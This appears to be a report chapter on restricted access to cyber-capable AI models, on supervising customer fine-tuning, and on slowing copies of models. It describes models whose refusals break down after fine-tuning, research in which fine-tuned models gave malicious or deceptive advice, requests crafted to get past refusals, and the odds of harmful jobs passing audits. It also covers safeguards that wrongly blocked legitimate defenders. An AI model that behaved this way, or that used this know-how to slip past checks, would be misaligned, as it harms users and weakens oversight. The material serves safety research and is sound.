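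### Anthropic's programme

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it at first limited access to a short list of organisations and did not plan to make the model generally available. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve participants, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, for example by scanning their own and open-source code for flaws.

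On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

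This criterion avoids some of the difficulty of judging intentions, because a company whose own software would be the target has an obvious reason to find the flaws before attackers do. But any one of its employees might have different intentions.

A week later, Anthropic began offering this class of model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, and selected partners got Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards block some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 1 September Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. TechSpot notes that the two models in each pair share one underlying model. Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures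 and safeguards* (2026).

With this design, a developer trains one model and can give a user more access by changing the safeguards. Ordinary users lose little on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the current pair, reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

The drawback is that the restricted capability is present in the model everyone uses, so anyone who can trick its safeguards can use the capability without applying for access. OpenAI tested its public models with requests written to get round their refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

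On 6 October Anthropic replaced its case-by-case selection with three tiers that security workers can apply for.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
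| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Members of Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access. With about 200 organisations and up to 25 users at each, at most about 5,000 people would have this access. The tiers loosen only the cybersecurity safeguards, so someone vetted to test the security of power grids gets no extra help with biological viruses. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

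Applicants for the higher tiers must also have stronger security, such as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Organisations attest that they have these controls. Anthropic asks for documents about an applicant's testing work, but it seems to rely largely on the applicant's word for these security measures.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started with a wider group. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview at the time. OpenAI wanted to reach as many defenders as it could verify, whereas Anthropic had chosen the organisations whose failure would hurt the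 most people.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw and offered defensive help, while the version for vetted users wrote the attack. The version for vetted users then refused to try it on a live system, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had given to a smaller group, carried out the test.

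In August OpenAI reorganised its levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the filters around the ordinary model but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. Red gives access to separate models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as ways to get round a login:

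| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, joining Blue makes almost no difference, so the important decision is whom to admit to Red. In OpenAI's own test, the tiers behaved as it intended, but the test didn't measure whether OpenAI had admitted the right people. OpenAI's checks include identity verification, legal attestations and monitoring. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is hard to steal remotely.

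OpenAI then restricted access much more tightly for Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI says a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. According to Fortune (2026), the testers include the US government, defenders of critical infrastructure and companies from the trusted-access scheme, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't check how well it chose.

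The two companies began with opposite approaches, but by the autumn their methods looked much alike. Each reserved its strongest cyber capability for a small group and offered a weaker version to a larger group.

### The breach on the first day

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, but a few members of a private online forum gained access to it on the day the company announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an outside contractor of Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports, and the group used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was running. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access. They had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

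Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The episode seems to have done no serious harm, but it is a poor result for a programme limited to about 50 chosen organisations. The group got in through a supplier, so vetting the partners could not have kept them out. A monitor that looks for attacks would probably miss harmless use like this. To catch it, a developer has to check that every request, including those from its own contractors, comes from someone on the list.

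### A screen that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a public service has a million users, ten of whom are malicious. The developer has a screen that correctly classifies 99% of malicious users and 99% of innocent users. On average, it catches 9.9 of the ten malicious users, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,990 innocent users, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand flagged users is malicious.

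In general, let *b* be the share of users who are malicious, *s* the chance that the screen flags a malicious user and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent one. Then

share of flagged users who are malicious = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term, which covers innocent people who are flagged, is much larger than the first, even if *f* is small. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would catch 0.1 more malicious users on average. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% would reduce false alarms from about 10,000 to 100, and about one in eleven flagged users would then be malicious.

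Suppose the developer keeps the dangerous capability out of the public version and 2,000 people apply for the restricted version. The table shows the results of applying the same 99% screen to several groups. All the numbers are invented.

| People screened | Malicious | Flagged | Malicious among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users | 10 | about 10,010 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 applicants | 5 | about 25 | 1 in 5 |
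| 2,000 applicants | 1 | about 21 | 1 in 21 |
| 300,000 applicants | 10 | about 3,010 | 1 in 300 |

The proportion improves only because malicious people are more likely than others to apply. If they were as rare among the applicants as among the million users, the proportion would still be one in a thousand. Either way, there would be much less work to do. At an hour each, one reviewer would need more than five years to examine 10,010 people, but only a few days to examine 25. The reviewer could even interview all 2,000 applicants in just over a year and catch some malicious people the automatic screen had missed.

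A small programme also has a disadvantage, because its malicious applicants will have prepared. They may have a real employer and a convincing description of their work. If the screen caught only half of them, two or three of the five would get the most dangerous version, so the developer still has to monitor people it has approved.

The last row matters because these programmes are meant to grow. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities. At that scale, a screen that wrongly flags 1% of applicants would turn away or delay thousands of defenders, and few developers could interview each of them at length.

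### Biologists who hid their purpose

Screening can let the wrong people in. Users whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons had got round its regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic's 154-page report of 10 September contains five case studies on biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the cases include possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In one case from May, described in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry.

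Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. It withheld the names of the people, their institutions, their countries and the biological agents. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company's explanation: the people were "working scientists", and "We do not assert that they intended harm".

Anthropic had investigated these people and had records of what they had asked, but it still would not say what they wanted. It would probably have learned less from an application form. They were working scientists, so they might well have passed a check of their qualifications. A reliable location check would have excluded them, but only because of where they were. Anthropic could ban them without determining their intent because they had evaded its regional controls and disguised their work. If all five projects were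 innocent, the bans hindered some legitimate research, which may be acceptable when the alternative is helping a weapons programme.

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from fraud to conventional weapons. Most of it involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation, or using a model's outputs to train another model. This is mildly encouraging for tiered access, but Fable came out only in June, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

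### Investigators whom the safeguards blocked

A restriction can also wrongly stop someone who has a good reason to use the capability. After the July break-in, safeguards on closed models blocked the work of Hugging Face's investigators. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the investigators had to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code from their logs, and that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

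Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) notes that the choice of model drew more attention than the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that Hugging Face had tried American models first.

The logs contained a real attack, so a better content filter would not have solved the problem. The developer needed to know who was sending the logs and why, which is a reason to check identity. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response and malware analysis. But its two-day target for decisions is too slow for a company already under attack, and many defenders won't think to enroll before they need it.

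Many defenders besides Hugging Face had found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Such errors are hard to count because most people rephrase a refused request or use another product, and few publish a report about it.

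### Privacy

Checking identities means collecting sensitive information. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that an outside firm, Persona, handles the identity checks, and that Anthropic says it does not train models on the data. As the Mythos breach showed, outside firms can be the weak point, and a leaked list of people with access to powerful attack tools would help anyone trying to steal that access.

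Monitoring has a larger drawback, because the provider may store sensitive data. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests and the model's answers for 30 days by default. A security team's requests may contain its customers' passwords or details of unrepaired flaws. Hugging Face said a second benefit of the open-weight model was that none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left Hugging Face's own systems.

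Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in storage they control, though the records will still be monitored automatically. Organisations that are already exempt from retention keep that exemption when they use the cyber programme for internal work. These arrangements are sensible, but they mainly help large customers. An independent researcher has to accept retention or go without the tiers. Since Anthropic lets everyone use its public models for ordinary tasks such as reviewing code and repairing known flaws, only people who want the restricted capability lose privacy, and for them it seems a fair exchange.

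### Small defenders

Project Glasswing's focus on attacks that could affect 100 million people almost necessarily excluded small defenders. The October tiers are much better for them because an individual can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. In AppSec Santa (2026), an independent researcher reports that, under the earlier, single-level version of the programme, Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them the same afternoon. The process can therefore be fast, but one case doesn't show how most applicants fare.

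The requirements are stricter for people who test systems by attacking them. Anthropic doesn't admit individuals to Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an established credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply evidence of recent work. A self-employed tester can't meet these conditions, however skilled. OpenAI does consider individuals for Daybreak Red.

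Both companies also offer protection without direct access to the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use its cyber models on behalf of their customers. The customer receives the findings and repairs, and the firm keeps control of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a similar arrangement, in which business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code. It also announces $35 million in credits for open-source security.

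This helps a small hospital or software project that needs protection and can find a provider. It does less for a small security firm, which may have to compete with large partners that have better tools.

### Company discretion

Axios calls the two developers "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced cyber capabilities. They also have money at stake. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so its decisions about whom to trust also determine who can buy from it. A large, high-spending firm may be treated more leniently than a critic or a competitor, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

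Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some discretion is necessary because a developer that suspects an attack has to act before it can prove anything, and a full explanation might teach the attacker how to pass next time. But those reasons are much weaker for ordinary rejections. October's published criteria improve on April's invitations because applicants can see what Anthropic wants and reapply after seven days with better evidence.

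Governments also influence who gets access. The US government reviews Specialized Access applications with Anthropic, which adds expertise but may worry foreign defenders. They already have one reason to worry, because after the launch in June the government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A defender who relies on a restricted model can therefore lose access without having done anything wrong.

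When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such large security projects. This body could start by hearing appeals from rejected applicants, which would require seeing the evidence but not running a model.

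## Supervising customers who train the model

Some customers want to change the model itself. An insurer, for example, may want to use thousands of its past decisions to teach a model to sort claims by the insurer's rules. A fine-tuning service lets the insurer do this without holding the weights. The customer uploads example requests with the answers it wants, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that copy on the provider's servers. Some services also offer reinforcement learning, for which the customer supplies tasks and a way to grade the model's attempts.

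The customer chooses the training data and the provider does everything else. The provider can therefore read the data before training, test the trained model before anyone uses it, and delete the model later. It couldn't do any of this if the customer had downloaded the weights.

The provider still has less control over fine-tuning than over ordinary use, in which people only send requests to a model the developer has finished and tested. A fine-tuning customer changes the weights, including any changes made by refusal training, so each private copy is a new model that the developer's earlier tests don't cover. Gomes uses this point to argue against policies that restrict only open weights, because fine-tuning removed safeguards from both Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo.

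### What the main providers offer

OpenAI is closing its self-service programme, and its list of retiring products, *Deprecations*, gives the dates. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, and can keep using their trained models until OpenAI retires the underlying model. That date is 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and the smallest GPT-4.1 model.

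The programme had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. A customer in the discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only the GPT-4.1 family was available for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's list doesn't give a reason for the closure. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Safety may have played a part, but that is also a guess.

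Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, has kept its fine-tuning service going. In February 2026 it extended the training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that hundreds of these customers had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions. In May Microsoft announced "gated" reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which suggests that customers need approval. GPT-5 had come out about nine months earlier, in August 2025.

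Tessl, a software vendor, reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, but it doesn't name the versions. Anthropic's 2024 announcement of fine-tuning on Bedrock covered Claude 3 Haiku, a small model.

Shutting down a fine-tuning service removes one way to misuse a closed model, but its customers still need to do their work. Some will manage by giving a newer model longer instructions. Others will fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody screens the data or tests the result.

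### How harmless training weakens refusals

A customer can damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training a model on ordinary, well-meant instructions and helpful answers could make it more likely to fulfil harmful requests.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Let *g* be the model's general readiness to comply and *h* its extra caution about harmful requests. Its score for complying is *g* on a harmless request and *g* − *h* on a harmful one, and

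probability of complying = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ)

With *g* = 2 and *h* = 5, the model complies with 88% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones. Suppose a customer trains it on harmless requests, all with helpful answers, until *g* reaches 4. It then complies with 98% of harmless requests and 27% of harmful ones. The training data contained no harmful requests and nothing that trained the model to stay cautious, so *h* did not change.

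The problem has persisted in later models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's service, some of them on harmless data. One model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The study of 21 open-weight models described earlier also found that harmless training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. An honest customer may never notice, because a firm that trains a model to sort insurance claims has little reason to ask it about weapons.

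### Bad behaviour that spreads

A model with weakened refusals still does harm only when someone asks for it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a narrow fault in the training data can make a model offer harm that nobody asked for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the request hadn't asked for. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed hostile views.

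*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code framed as teaching material. Neither model showed the same effect, so neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code by itself can explain it. The effect seems to depend on the model learning to give flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

The altered GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some cases.

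Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to spot it.

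Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran the comparison on a small open-weight Qwen model. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, above 50 for coherence. Before any fine-tuning, 0.08% of the Qwen model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

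| Field of the training data | After correct answers | After bad answers | After bad answers plus 5% safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Law | 0.3% | 25.3% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 0.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Security | 0.1% | 26.3% | 1.3% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between correct and bad answers is large in every field except programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers have found the effect in several model families and sizes. But models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things.

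### Why it might spread

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, so the model also takes on the rest of a villain's behaviour.

Another toy example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model starts with a 99% chance of answering as an honest expert and a 1% chance of answering as a malicious one. The honest expert writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 60% of the time, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious expert by 60/2 = 30. Its probability rises to 23% after one example and 90% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both experts would have supplied it and the odds would not change, which matches the teaching control. Real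 training doesn't calculate probabilities in this way, but it does favour whatever makes the training data more likely.

The direct evidence comes from the model's internal signals. Wang and colleagues found a pattern that is active when a model reads the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening those patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

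*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the alignment that a model learned earlier. This would connect the effect to the loss of refusals through harmless training. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. If the effect came only from losing safety training, that model should have changed little. A third explanation, which is compatible with the idea of characters, is that a model learns to be bad in general more easily than to be bad in one field, because being bad in general takes smaller changes to the weights.

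Some results don't fully fit the proposed explanations. Vetter and colleagues traced the villainous patterns to stories about domination and harmful characters, but training on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 51% when researchers pushed a model away from the villainous pattern during training. The experiment used one small model, one type of data and one run for each condition, and a related method reduced misalignment elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody can yet test one against another. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on a defence that works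 only if one particular explanation is right.

### Undoing the effect

A small amount of good training can reverse most of the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, though in their summary they give 200 as the number needed for full suppression. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

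The idea of characters also predicts this. In the toy example, the honest expert gives a secure answer 98% of the time and the malicious one 40% of the time, so each secure answer multiplies the malicious character's odds by about 0.41. Eight secure answers would bring its probability back below 1%.

The model was more likely to write insecure code after retraining on the health advice than after retraining on the secure programs. Correct data from another field mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading and did less to fix the insecure code itself. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels. Wang and colleagues caution that light retraining may not cure other kinds of misalignment.

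### Screening the data

A provider that wants to keep offering fine-tuning can supervise each job in six steps:

1. Verify who the customer is, as for any restricted capability.
2. Screen the training data.
3. Mix safety examples into the training.
4. Test the altered model against the original.
5. Monitor the model in use.
6. Suspend it if it causes harm or the customer breaks the terms.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company does the second step for models of the GPT-4 generation. A program checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, which customers can't change, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which category caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

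Such a filter can stop honest work. Ayala (2025) reported in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Microsoft's filter had rejected a job because of 70 violent examples, which her organisation needed to build a classifier. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer complained that the company had rejected data that its own moderation tool had not flagged. These are customers' unverified reports, and they don't show how often such errors happen.

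Microsoft's four categories also barely cover whether an answer is correct. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, and when 75% of the code was insecure. They warn that smaller shares of bad data can also affect a model. If a quarter of the examples are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one bad example. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. The reviewer also has to know the field well enough to recognise a mistake, so a provider with thousands of customers would need experts in many fields, from tax law to car repair.

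Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could detect harmful fine-tuning jobs that had passed ordinary content moderation. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each job for risk. When it could see only the training data, it detected 23.1% of the harmful jobs, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Harmful training can sometimes pass data screening, so the provider has to test the resulting model too.

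### Adding safety examples

Between screening and testing, the provider can change the training itself. Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to do this and got the best overall results by mixing in good examples equal to 5% of the customer's data. They chose the examples with this score:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of the original model) / loss of the original model

A high score means that the original model predicts the answer well and misaligned models predict it badly, so training on that answer pulls the model away from misalignment. Training on high-scoring answers reduced misaligned answers to general questions by about 94% on average (last column of the table above). It requires roughly 5% more training, plus scoring the examples once.

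The method reduces only the spread of the bad behaviour to other fields. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to medical questions 52% of the time, with or without the added examples. Kaczér and colleagues counted this in the method's favour because they wanted customers to be able to teach unusual behaviour. But it also means that a model that passes a general test may still give patients dangerous advice. The team left refusals out of the added examples because including them led to more incoherent answers, so the result doesn't show whether the method protects refusals. A provider would have to test that separately.

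The alternatives had other costs. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss on the customer's data + λ × difference from the original model's outputs

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced general misalignment by about 90%, but the model then could not learn a harmless task in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. It scored 0% or 1% on the altered versions, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. It did learn to answer questions in Faroese, so the penalty may matter only for very unusual tasks. Another method activates an "evil" internal signal during training so that the weights don't need to move in that direction. It reduced misalignment by 97%. But in a reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, a strong version of it cut accuracy from 66% to 38%, while ordinary training raised it to 91%.

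### Testing the altered model

After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the customer's model and looks for the same four kinds of harmful content. If the model produces too much of it, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft also lets ordinary users in the customer's organisation train a model, but only an owner can deploy it, which gives the customer a chance to catch its own mistakes.

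Egler and colleagues provide the best measurements of what tests like these detect. They ran their auditor 20 times on each of eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, and varied what it could use.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs detected, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to the original and altered models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
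| The training data | 23.1% |
| All of these and other tools | 56.2% |

The auditor did best when it could read the data, work out what the customer might be teaching, and choose its questions accordingly. A provider that keeps data screening and model testing in separate departments would lose some of this benefit.

The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks, because a 1% false-alarm rate across 100 audits of harmless jobs means just one false alarm. When the auditor lost only its tool for running small programs, its detection rate at that threshold fell to 4.2%. With 5% false alarms, the two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%. It would therefore be safer to expect the auditor to catch about 60% of harmful jobs while flagging one honest customer in twenty. Combining ten audits may be better. With only the data and its own questions, a lead auditor that reviewed ten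 separate audits detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

Some alarms about harmless jobs were partly justified. The Kashmiri model, for example, had become less reliable at refusing. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, and perhaps an offer to repair the model, before anyone accuses the customer.

Detecting 56% of harmful jobs also means missing 44%, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt faces an independent audit, the chance of getting at least one of three harmful models through is

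1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

An attacker who knows which jobs the auditor tends to miss would do even better. If the provider bans customers after their first confirmed detection, an attacker has only a 44% chance of succeeding, unless they can return under another name. Checking customers' identities helps prevent that.

Comparing the trained model with the original shows what the customer's training changed. Wang's version of GPT-4o without safety training already scored 7% for misalignment before it was trained on bad advice, and a tester who saw only the final model might have blamed the customer for all the misalignment. Small changes take many test requests to detect. If the share of harmful answers doubles from 2% to 4%, a test of 330 requests would show a rise from about 7 harmful answers to 13, which could plausibly be chance. With 2,000 requests, the rise would be from 40 to 80, which would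 be hard to dismiss.

The provider can also look inside the model, because it holds the weights. In Wang's study, the signal associated with villainous characters separated the misaligned models from the others without error. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and ordinary tests still found no misaligned answers. This rise could give early warning, although the researchers were looking for a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about.

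### Monitoring and suspension

A customer's model may behave differently with real users than it did in tests, so the provider needs to monitor it in use. Egler and colleagues left this to later work, and their detection rates apply only before deployment. Monitoring should at least use the results of the earlier audit. For example, if an altered model barely passed on medical advice, the provider could check a larger share of its medical conversations.

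The private copies stay on the provider's servers, so it can retest them whenever its tests improve. It needs to record which version of a test each model passed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model had failed the company's safety tests even though the same data and settings had produced one that passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably in the testing.

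Suspension is quick and reliable, but it can shut down an honest customer's product overnight. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to retire one sooner for safety reasons. If the customer's data contained an honest mistake, the provider can suspend the model, have the customer correct the faulty examples, and retrain it on the corrected ones. Wang's results suggest that a few hundred corrected examples from the same field may be enough, but the provider should rerun all the tests before restoring the model.

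## Slowing copies and using the time gained

A provider can suspend a model only on its own servers, so a capability it withholds can still reach other people in three ways. Someone can steal or leak the weights. Another developer can train its own model on the first model's answers (distillation), or reach the same level independently, which gets easier as methods improve and costs fall. Restrictions can slow all three, giving defenders time to prepare.

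### Stolen weights

Theft is the quickest way to copy a model because the thief gets all of it at once. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied. About a week later, in the best-known leak so far, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. The leak probably did little lasting harm, because LLaMA was weak by later standards and Meta let anyone download its successor, Llama 2, a few months later.

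Giving copies of the weights to many people makes a leak likely even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If each of 1,000 holders has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a year, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one leak. Anthropic's partners use Mythos through a server, so they have no copy of the weights to leak.

The server still needs protection. In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional attackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. RAND thought level 5 would take years to reach and need help from governments. When Anthropic tightened its security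 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in less than eight hours. At 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take 32 days, which gives the company much longer to notice the theft.

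### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. A developer that wants to distil a stronger model goes through these steps:

1. Send the stronger model a very large number of requests.
2. Save its answers and, if possible, its written reasoning.
3. Discard the answers that are wrong or useless.
4. Fine-tune the weaker model to predict the rest.

The update rule is the same as in any other training, but the stronger model supplies the labels. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that this method is legitimate and common, and that leading developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects to competitors who do it secretly, through fake accounts and against its terms.

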